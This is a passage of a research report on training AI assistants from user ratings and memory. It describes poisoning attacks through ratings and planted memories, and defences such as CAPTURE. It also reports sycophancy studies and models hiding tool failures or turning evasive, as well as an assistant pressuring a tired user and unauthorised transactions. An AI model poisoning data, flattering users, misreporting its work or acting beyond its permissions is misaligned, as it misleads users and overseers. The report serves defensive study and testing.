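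There is also evidence on the other side. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with a hidden fondness for a subject such as Catholicism write short answers to everyday prompts, then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the fondness. Here the share of poisoned examples decided the outcome: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The rough formula suggests a possible reason. This attack spreads a faint bias across all subjects, so nearly every clean example opposes it and q is close to 1, whereas almost no clean examples oppose a false claim about one obscure subject.

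Clean data can even strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete name. Afterwards, about 8 percent of its answers to Michael on other subjects sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice gets a modern bird name, the figure rose to about 72 percent, while answers to users with other names rarely changed. Every example in the original set contained both the name and the bird question, so only the clean examples showed that the old-fashioned style depended on the name. A developer who trained a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect, and the attack still needed a minimum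 number of poisoned examples.

### Planted memories and real changes of mind

An attacker who wants to influence only one person can plant a false memory in her assistant instead of trying to change the shared weights. Ordinary memories can also weaken safeguards, but by accident. Suppose the tenant's assistant has noted that she wants her whole deposit back, and weeks later it reads the sentence "I'd rather settle for half." She may have changed her mind, or she may just be tired or sarcastic. The sentence may also come from a "guide for tenants" that her landlord sent and she asked the assistant to summarise.

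Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, try to tell these cases apart. Two clues are cheap to obtain: how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference, and which channel the new sentence arrived through. The researchers prove that any rule relying only on these clues must satisfy

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

The number δ measures how differently the two clues are distributed for planted claims and genuine changes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. On a matched set of examples, the researchers estimated δ at 0.335, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66.5 percent. A filter that trusted only the user's own messages came almost exactly to that minimum, accepting 20.8 percent of the planted claims and rejecting 45.6 percent of the genuine changes. Making such a filter stricter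 or looser would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

CAPTURE therefore uses the whole conversation history. A small language model extracts each claim about the user's preferences, along with how widely it applies and how long it should last. Another component, trained on labelled examples, then chooses among six actions: keep the old note, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user. It asks when it is too uncertain to choose, with a limit of one question in twelve interactions. A quarantined claim can't influence any reply, and the software deletes it after about 14 days unless later evidence supports it.

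The researchers tested the system on 480 conversations with 96 simulated users. The table gives the results in percent.

| Method | Planted claims that changed a reply | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints saved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent notes | 51.6 | 85.7 | 41.2 |
| Trust only the user's messages | 20.0 | 74.1 | 19.6 |
| Standard neural network, same training labels | 15.9 | 82.1 | 12.4 |
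| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 83.5 | 8.9 |

CAPTURE offers the best balance, but most of its advantage over the simple rules comes from the training labels. A standard network trained on the same labels did almost as well. CAPTURE still let through about one in nine planted claims and failed to follow about one in six genuine changes, mostly ones the user had only hinted at. Half of the successful attacks were in the user's own messages, as would happen if the tenant pasted a paragraph of the landlord's guide into the chat. Another fifth repeated a small shift over many turns, which looks much like a person gradually changing her mind.

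When the researchers gave an attacker a copy of CAPTURE's weights and let it try 32 wordings of each claim, the attacker's success rate rose to 24.7 percent. The filter that trusts only the user's messages let through 22.1 percent under the same attack, a difference within the margin of error, though CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes than the filter did. The researchers also inserted attacks into the recorded conversations of 40 real people. Of these attacks, 12 percent succeeded against CAPTURE and 15 percent against the filter, a difference that is also too small to mean much.

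### Which defences have researchers tested?

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTURE doesn't protect shared weights. Chu (2026) argues more generally, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, that a control on one part of an agent cannot detect an attack on another. A developer who trains on users' ratings needs separate defences against attacks made through those ratings.

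The simplest defense is to limit how much one account can contribute. But if the number of bad examples matters more than their share, a percentage cap like Meta's is the wrong kind of limit, because 3 percent of a million ratings is 30,000. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker who needed 250 would have to run 50 accounts, which would inconvenience but hardly stop someone who can buy fake accounts in bulk. Hillel and colleagues did not simulate such a cap, so their results can't show how well one would work.

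Checks on rated content have been tested more, with discouraging results. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven ways of cleaning their poisoned data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they gave a language model an exact description of the attack and had it remove suspicious examples. In another, they had a model paraphrase every answer. But their attack was unusually well hidden. The landlord's would be easier to spot because the false claim has to appear in the reply he rates. A program can also scan rated code for known security flaws, which would address the most successful attack in the MIT study. False claims about obscure subjects are harder to catch because the checker may lack the information to recognize them.

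A reward signal that doesn't come from users could help where a filter fails. If a developer also scores replies for accuracy, a thumbs-up on a false claim has to outweigh a penalty. The MIT simulation had no such signal, which is one reason its success rates may overstate the danger to products that combine several signals. The second signal has to be independent of user ratings, because a reward model trained on the same ratings would learn the same false claim.

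Some defences work on the model after training. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports that its defence still worked when the trigger was the innocuous phrase "As my personal assistant", and that the model lost little of its ordinary ability. The test covered backdoors in instruction data, so it doesn't show whether the defence would work against a false claim learned from ratings, which needs no trigger. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning a trained model sometimes revealed their attack, but less often when a password activated it.

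Provenance records show where each piece of data came from. In CAPTURE, removing this information raised the success rate of planted claims by 14 percentage points. Knowing which channel the data came through is less informative for pooled feedback, because the landlord submits ratings through the same button as everyone else. A developer would therefore need to record the account behind each rating, the account's history and the model version. These records would also let the developer find an attacker's other ratings later and retrain without them.

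CAPTURE also supports delayed use. In 58 percent of the blocked attacks, the claim was quarantined and nothing later confirmed it. A developer could likewise hold back ratings on a subject until unconnected accounts agreed, but this would discard honest corrections on subjects that few people ask about. The delay also conflicts with rapid training on live feedback. At one release every five hours, Cursor would release about 67 versions during a 14-day quarantine, and the ratings would then apply to a model that nobody was using any more.

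## Does a good rating mean the user was helped?

Ratings could mislead a developer even if they were all honest. A user who presses thumbs-up may mean that she enjoyed the reply, that it did what she asked, or that it left her better off, and the button doesn't record which.

Suppose an accountant tells her assistant that she is going to quit her job and open a café. She wants a resignation letter and, fairly obviously, some encouragement. The assistant calls her brave and writes the letter, and she gives it a thumbs-up. Her rating might reflect any of four things.

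| What the rating might track | What it would mean for the accountant | When anyone could know |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure now | She feels understood and less afraid | Within seconds |
| Satisfaction on reflection | Knowing more, she is still glad of the advice | After weeks or months |
| Success at the task | The letter gives the correct notice and she keeps her bonus | When she leaves |
| Longer-term interests | Her life goes better, by her own deeper values, than if she had stayed | After years, if ever |

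The quality of a reply, the soundness of the decision it supports, and the user's later satisfaction can occur in almost any combination of good and bad. Suppose an assistant writes a letter for a user who plans to open a café. A faultless letter can help her carry out a bad decision. She may regret a sound decision because a burst pipe closed the café, or stay content with a poor one because she never sees how her life would otherwise have gone. A thumbs-up given a minute after the reply is good evidence that it pleased her, fair evidence of the letter's quality if she read it carefully, and weak evidence of anything else.

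### Affirmed, and less willing to apologise

The best experimental evidence that a reply can please users without serving their interests comes from studies of quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human judgements. They measured how often replies that took a clear position explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models affirmed the user 48 percent more often than people, who did so 39 percent of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the user 47 percent of the time.

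The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with those writers in 51 percent of cases. Strangers voting online may be harsher than a friend, although a check against paid raters gave similar results. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the rates may not hold for late-2026 products.

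In the main experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. Half got an assistant that affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half got one that disapproved. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Effect of the affirming assistant | 95% interval | Relative change |
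|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 | +9% |
| Willingness to use the assistant again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 | +13% |

The assistant that made people less willing to apologise also got better ratings. Another 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after an affirming one.

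Two obvious remedies failed. A neutral, machine-like tone influenced people's judgement as much as a warm one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its effect on them.

The size of the preference needs careful interpretation because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. They left out a neutral condition because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference in comparisons probably explains why Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared extra flattery with ordinary agreement, found the opposite preference.

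The live experiment also couldn't establish who was right in each participant's quarrel. Someone who refuses to apologise after being mistreated may be acting in her own interests. The researchers explain in their 2025 preprint of the same title that they asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing anyone. They measured intentions after one conversation, and all participants were English speakers in the United States. The experiment shows that an affirming assistant can change people's judgement and get a higher rating for it, but it doesn't show that their relationships suffered.

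### How users rated disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for related harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The accountant's assistant could disempower her by confirming a baseless suspicion that her manager is plotting against her, declaring that quitting is the right thing to do, or scripting every message she sends him.

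A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers had Claude models rate each conversation's *potential* for disempowerment, from none to severe. The most common kind of severe potential was for false beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

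Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values. Typically they had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since the method could detect regret only when users came back to express it.

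The researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with any of the three kinds of potential, and to those in which they appeared to have already adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had already been distorted, and those signs often included regret. Users therefore often approved of conversations that had harmed them, unless they had noticed the harm.

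This doesn't prove that users preferred the disempowering replies. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't know how the same person would have rated a different answer. Some users may want to hand over decisions, and the scale counts regularly asking "what should I do" about significant matters as moderate potential for disempowerment. The classifier is also less precise than its validation suggests. Over 95 percent of its labels fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

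The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the ones with the highest reward. Selecting replies this way did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The reward model did better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it offered little protection against disempowering replies.

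### Does relying on an assistant leave people worse off?

Someone who turns to an assistant every evening for comfort might rate each conversation highly even if the habit is bad for her. Only studies that follow people over time can detect such harm, and their results so far are mixed.

The trials give little support to the strongest fears or the strongest hopes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people. That last result relies on participants' own impressions, and they were not randomly assigned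 to see the chatbot as human.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal calculations, to vary how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with its user. They turned it up or down for different participants over 20 daily sessions. The main result of another randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, was that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, according to *Tailored to you* (2026). According to *Who's in Charge?*, neither trial found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being.

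People don't follow advice blindly, though. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that was poorly justified. This is reassuring about bad arguments, but less so about a reply that sounds reasonable and leaves out the main objection.

Observational studies of AI companions are more worrying. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less human interaction and, through that, lower well-being. Cause and effect are hard to separate because people with weaker social networks are more likely to seek a chatbot's company, as *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) notes. That paper's interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions found positive, neutral and negative outcomes. Its explanation is that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings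 to it.

If this is right, an average effect of zero could hide benefits for some people and harm to others. Thirty interviews can't establish that, and a trial with 183 participants is too small to show much about a vulnerable minority. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that every attached user is harmed, and it gives no reason to treat frequent use or high ratings as signs of well-being.

### Asking again later

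The simplest improvement would be to ask for a second rating later. The accountant's assistant could ask her after two months whether she was glad of its advice, and the developer could attach her answer to the original conversation.

There is good evidence that a rating given after the user learns the outcome can contain information that an immediate one lacks. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants rated the service, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and then everyone rated the service again. For a chatbot trained on immediate approval, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5.

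Only minutes separated these two ratings. If users were asked for a rating after two months, many wouldn't answer, and those who did might be unusually pleased or angry. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, so the ratings would no longer be on-policy.

A later rating will reflect the mistake only if the user has discovered it by then, which doesn't always happen. Most of the Claude users who appeared to have acted on a false belief still held it, so a later rating would presumably have been just as favourable.

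### Showing people a simulated outcome

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) tries to base ratings on outcomes without waiting for real ones. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A *world model*, which predicts what will happen, then produces an outcome, and a judge rates the assistant after seeing it.

Liang and colleagues explain the benefit by asking whose expectations determine the score. Suppose a successful café is worth 10 to the accountant, a failed one costs her 5, and its true chance of success is 30 percent. If a judge believes the chance is p, he will value the decision to open it at

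10p − 5(1 − p).

A candid reply leaves the judge's estimate, p, at 0.3, which gives a score of −0.5. A glowing reply might raise p to 0.8, which gives a score of 7. Under ordinary feedback, the assistant scores higher by making the judge optimistic. If the outcomes come from a world model that doesn't take the reply as input, the chance stays at 30 percent whatever the assistant claims. The assistant can then raise its score only by helping the user make a better decision. Even if the world model is wrong about the café, this doesn't create an incentive to deceive, because the assistant can't influence the error.

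The researchers trained small Llama models to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses, using a larger Llama model as both the simulated user and the world model. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but the actual value of users' choices fell below zero. In one example, the model wrongly claimed that two products had 8K resolution. The 200 human participants used either a model trained on immediate ratings or one trained with simulated hindsight.

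| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that mostly misled them. This is the most direct demonstration available that users can give good ratings to a chatbot that didn't help them.

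The method suits shopping unusually well because the requirement was explicit and the simulation could look up the answer. If an accountant is deciding whether to open a café, the simulation can't look up how she will feel about running it. Its account of her next five years would mostly contain the model's own assumptions, perhaps including a general optimism about following one's dreams. The protection also disappears if the world model has access to the conversation, because the assistant's enthusiastic replies could then bias the predicted outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be insufficient for decisions with many stages. Farquhar and colleagues' objection also applies, since rewarding later outcomes can teach a model to game the reward over several steps.

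### Measuring what happened

A developer could measure the result instead of asking for the user's opinion, so that flattery can't change the score. In the shopping study, a purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spent £500 when £400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

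For the accountant, a program could check that the letter gave the correct notice. Her longer-term interests would require cruder measures, such as her income or her answers to a well-being questionnaire. Luettgau and colleagues' trial shows why these longer-term measures are worth having. Many participants followed the advice, which a developer might have taken as success, but their well-being showed no lasting improvement.

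One person's outcome shows little about one piece of advice. If a user leaves her job on an assistant's advice, her income next year depends on many things, and nobody can observe what would have happened if she had stayed. Researchers can solve this by randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant and comparing the groups, so outcome measures are better suited to judging a whole version than to scoring individual replies.

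Choosing a measure also means deciding what matters. An assistant that learned from users' incomes would discourage almost anyone from leaving accountancy for a café, including people who would gladly accept less money. Detailed measurement would require the developer to track a user's finances, health and moods for years, which the user might reasonably refuse.

### Who may overrule a satisfied adult?

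All three methods allow a developer to disregard a competent adult's sincere rating. If the accountant is happy with the encouragement, it isn't obvious what gives a company the right to decide that she was badly served.

The case for leaving her rating alone is that she knows her own values better than the company does, and that adults are free to take risks and to ask others to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* accepts much of this. It holds that people must discover their values for themselves, and warns that even a well-intentioned assistant may disempower them by substituting its judgement for theirs. It also notes that deference isn't harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors. By this standard, an assistant that lectures her about prudence could be as much at fault as one that encourages her.

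The opposing argument is that the user's approval may not be informed. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the affirming assistant "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own views. They expect the market to do little to correct this, because affirmation brings people back, and they want regulators to be able to require audits before release. However, such an audit needs a standard for excessive affirmation. Their study relied partly on the verdicts of a Reddit forum, whose members have no special authority over how someone else should live.

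Much of this dispute is easier to resolve if we separate overruling a person's choice from discounting her rating. The assistant would obstruct a lawful decision that is hers to make if it refused to write the letter, but not if it wrote the letter and mentioned that her savings would cover only four months of rent. The developer can also decline to train on her thumbs-up without depriving her of anything she is entitled to, because her right to run her own life doesn't include a right to shape the advice other people get.

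The grounds for intervening also differ in strength. Correcting a factual mistake respects her aims, because she wants a café that survives. Other people's interests can justify limits even if those limits leave her dissatisfied. *Who's in Charge?* argues that immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis. The weakest ground is the company's view that security matters more than independence, because a reasonable person could disagree.

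A user's gratitude afterwards doesn't show that an intervention was right. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, imagines an exhausted employee who tells her assistant several times that she doesn't want to write a report that night. The assistant keeps pressing, citing what it has learned about her fear of losing her job, until she gives in. She finishes the report, feels proud and trusts the assistant more. Her approval would reward the assistant for wearing her down.

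### When the assistant changes the judge

The exhausted employee approved afterwards partly because the assistant had changed her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem formally. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions. If it maximises her future satisfaction, it could also soothe her worries about health until she is happy to eat badly.

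Reinforcement learning usually assumes that each person has one fixed reward function, which hides this problem. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward depend on a person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions and can be changed by the assistant's actions. The developer then has to choose which θ to use when evaluating each action.

Another of their examples shows how much depends on that choice. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. His original self values the first exposure at −100, and the self it creates values each later one at +100. If each moment counts as Bob judges it at the time, n exposures are worth

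−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

which is positive from the third exposure on. If the final Bob judges everything in retrospect, even a single exposure is worth +100. Retrospective judgement is what delayed and hindsight ratings collect, so these methods can reward an assistant for changing a person as well as for helping her.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the judge and find a serious weakness in each.

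| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing her if it pays off later |
| The person at the end | Gives no weight to what she wanted before |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views she might have outgrown |
| The person she would have become without the assistant | Gives up on the assistant helping her to improve her views |
| The person at each moment, if the assistant leaves her natural development unchanged | May permit little except doing nothing |
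| The person now, counting only the next step | Can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of her that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version she might become, none of whom may be worse off than without the assistant | May permit only doing nothing |

Judging an assistant by what its user wanted at the start can fail in the accountant's case, even though it looks like the safest way to prevent manipulation. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would keep him writing however miserable he became. The accountant might likewise come to hate running a café and want her assistant's help to leave it.

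The rule that protects every version of her is the most cautious, and it leads to fairly sensible advice here. Whether she opens the café or stays in accountancy, she would be glad that the assistant had checked her notice period and worked out how long her savings would last. But the two versions of her might disagree about the encouragement, so an assistant that followed the rule strictly would leave it out, even though she asked for it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will resolve such conflicts. They remain cautiously optimistic about assistants, because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a definition.

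## What should be tested before release?

Developers can't wait for everyone to agree on how an assistant should treat a person whose wishes change. They can decide beforehand which behaviour they would regret releasing, and look for it. For an assistant trained partly on its users' approval, a sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Write down how the assistant should behave.
2. List the bad behaviour that the training signal would reward.
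3. Build a test for each item on the list.
4. Decide which results would stop the release, before anyone sees the scores.
5. Give the new version to a few people, then gradually to more.

A team that chooses its pass marks after seeing the scores can easily explain away a bad score. For the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no pass mark for sycophancy.

### From the reward to a list of failures

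OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of intended behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out. OpenAI concluded afterwards that stated goals need strong tests. To be testable, the statement has to be specific enough to settle particular cases. Two judges will mostly agree about whether a reply mentioned that the airline's site had rejected the card, even if they disagree about whether the reply was "honest".

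A developer can look for likely failures by asking, for each thing that the training or the product rewards, what would increase it without helping the user.

| What is rewarded | Failure to expect | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a reply | Agreeing with a mistaken user | Paired prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion | The same prompt repeated, to measure chance variation |
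| Approval over a whole conversation | Giving in, or drifting into bad advice | Long conversations with simulated users | Users who are right to object |
| A close fit to the user | Weaker refusals, misplaced personal details | The same prompts with memory on and off | Harmless requests, to catch needless refusals |
| A satisfying final message | False reports of success | Tasks with tool failures that the user can't see | The same tasks with working tools |
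| Frequent return visits | Dependence, and poor replies in a crisis | Users who show signs of either | Users who are merely sad or busy |

The controls matter because a model can pass a one-sided test by responding the same way in every case. For example, a model that contradicts every user never agrees with a false belief, and a model that reports every booking as failed never hides a failure.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, that evaluation must cover long-term effectiveness, adaptability and user satisfaction as well as static correctness. Satisfaction should be measured, but it is a weak safety test for an assistant whose training has already raised it.

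### How each test works

To test with paired prompts, the developer writes two versions of a question that differ only in the opinion the user states. For example, a tenant gives the dates of her tenancy, then adds either "I think my landlord has missed the deadline" or "I think my landlord still has a week." The facts are the same, so the answer should be too. If the assistant says the deadline has passed in 70 percent of replies to the first version and 40 percent of replies to the second, her opinion has shifted the rate by 30 percentage points. The developer has to sample each version many times, because a model that ignored her opinion and guessed at random would still give different answers to a single pair half the time.

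A good score on short tests is weak evidence by itself, because recent models that resist a single objection often give in over 25 turns. Longer tests need a user who responds to what the assistant writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, describes such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Another model plays a realistic but adversarial user, and a judge checks every reply instead of only the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

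OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that comply with its policies, which can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If 99 percent of replies are safe and failures are independent, about four in ten conversations with 50 replies will contain at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Developers should report the share of conversations that contain an unsafe reply as well as the share of replies that are unsafe.

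OpenAI also tested how failures accumulate over a series of related tasks. During the series, what its dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, were allowed to do changed without notice. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6 percent of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, 19.7 percent did. If every task carried the same risk, a rate of 8.6 percent over seven tasks would imply about 14 percent over twelve. The risk per task may grow as the work goes on, though some of the difference could be chance.

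To test memory, a developer sends identical requests to two copies of the assistant, one of which has access to the user's notes. Guo and colleagues gave both copies the same prompt template, so that only the personal information differed. For one fictional user, Audrey, memory raised the rate of harmful replies on a standard safety test from 1.4 to 5.8 percent. Each kind of request should have its own pass mark, because an average can hide changes in opposite directions. With Qwen3-235B and the memory system Mem0, harmful replies to privacy requests fell from 12.0 to 5.8 percent even though the average over all categories rose. Some of the notes should relate to the harmful request, since such notes caused most of the increase in harmful replies in the PS-Bench experiments.

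Hidden tool failures are the easiest to score, because the developer has a record of what the tool did. In OpenAI's simplest test, the model gets a question that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is disabled. OpenAI then checks whether the model discloses this in its final message. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the problem in 1.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 77.8 percent. OpenAI ran this test without the instructions it normally uses in its products to prevent such deception. It also revised some of its alignment tests during September, which may be why the main part of the card gives the difference between the two models as tenfold instead of nearly fiftyfold. A pass mark therefore needs to specify the version of the test.

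Tests for a booking assistant should include subtler failures, such as a payment that times out or a ticket for the wrong day. The judge should compare the assistant's final message with the tool's record and count evasions as well as lies, because the booking model that Williams and colleagues trained became evasive after a filter stopped it from lying.

Tests for dependence and crisis need specialists, since an engineer may not recognise a bad answer to someone in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental-health experts helped improve ChatGPT's default model, and that replies falling short of the desired behaviour became 65 to 80 percent less common. OpenAI also created new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which language models graded. However, it published the baseline results of these tests on 27 October, more than three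 weeks after deploying the update. By the following October, its tests also included MentalHealthBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

The most useful tests of how a model responds to a crisis use ambiguous conversations. In some of OpenAI's tests, the conversation as a whole shows that the user may harm herself or someone else, but no single message does. A model that recognises only explicit statements would pass a test made up of them, so the test wouldn't reveal the flaw.

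Finally, developers should run tests at the settings people use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because the vast majority of use happens there. Developers also need to test both the model on its own and the finished product. In simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0 percent on its own and 7.4 percent with a policy on when to ask for confirmation. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8 and 4.3 percent. The rate without the policy shows what would happen if the policy failed, and the rate with it is closer to what a customer would experience.

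### Approval in an A/B test is not a second opinion

Random assignment makes an A/B test a very good way to measure the effects of a new version, but the outcomes developers usually track can be misleading. In its 2025 review, OpenAI listed thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, and a more flattering model could improve all three.

Suppose a user's approval depends on how much a reply helps her, h, and on how pleasant it is to read whether or not it helps, c. The A/B test then measures

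change in approval = change in h + change in c.

A 3-point rise in thumbs-ups could mean that the new version is 3 points more helpful, or that it is 2 points less helpful and 5 points more pleasant. The ratings can't separate these cases, and training on approval has already pushed up the same sum of helpfulness and pleasantness. At Meta, the reward model already predicted hearts well, so there was little doubt that training would increase them. The rise in hearts in the A/B test confirmed that the training had worked as designed, but it didn't show whether the engineers had chosen the right design.

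An independent check needs a measure that the assistant can't raise by being pleasant. For tasks, the developer can compare the two groups using tool records, such as the number of bookings that exist. For advice, specialists can compare replies from both versions without being told which is which, or the developer can ask some users again after the outcome is known. The developer should look at the extremes as well as the average. If total use is unchanged but the number of people who talk to the assistant for five hours a day has doubled, the average would hide what may be the test's most important result.

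The developer should decide in advance how much approval it is willing to lose. An assistant that starts telling tenants they have miscounted will probably get fewer thumbs-ups from them. If any fall in approval during the A/B test stops a release, the developer will reject fixes for the problems found in the sycophancy tests.

An A/B test uses real people who haven't meaningfully agreed to be test subjects, so it should come after the crisis tests.

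### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable and 10 percent of their conversations go wrong, while everyone else's go well. If all users talk to the assistant equally often, the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent. The chance that a random sample of 300 conversations contains no failure is

(1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

A developer who read 300 random conversations would probably find no failures. If all 300 came from vulnerable users, the developer would expect to find about 30. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 1,500 random conversations, but only 29 from vulnerable users.

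A test that finds no failures can also miss a substantial failure rate. If a developer sees no failures in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. A failure rate of p produces no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which is about 5 percent when pn is 3. After 300 conversations without a failure, the overall failure rate could still be 1 percent. If all the failures fell on the vulnerable 2 percent, half of that group's conversations would go wrong.

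The rule assumes that trials are independent. OpenAI sent its dots 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks written by another model, and no attack succeeded. If every attack counts as a separate trial, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.02 percent. But the emails came in 100 batches of 500, and an assistant that has noticed one suspicious email may be more careful with the rest of its batch. Counting each batch as one trial means that attacks might succeed in up to 3 percent of batches.

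Small tests leave wide margins too. When OpenAI explicitly changed a dot's permissions halfway through a task, the dot adapted correctly in all 17 cases. This is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 16 percent. (For so few trials, the exact calculation differs a little from 3/n.)

When samples are small, good models can also often fail a strict test. Suppose a developer will tolerate a failure rate of 1 percent in crisis conversations and requires 300 test conversations without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would still fail this test 78 percent of the time. The developer then has to run a larger test that allows a few failures, or accept that it will often hold back a version that was good enough. Holding back good versions seems defensible for the most serious harms but would be silly for mild flattery.

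To sample from the vulnerable group, a developer can write simulated users with known difficulties or use a classifier to find real conversations with signs of distress. Both methods favour kinds of vulnerability that someone has already thought of, so the random sample is still worth reading. The developer also needs it to estimate how common the failures are overall.

### Tests built from real conversations

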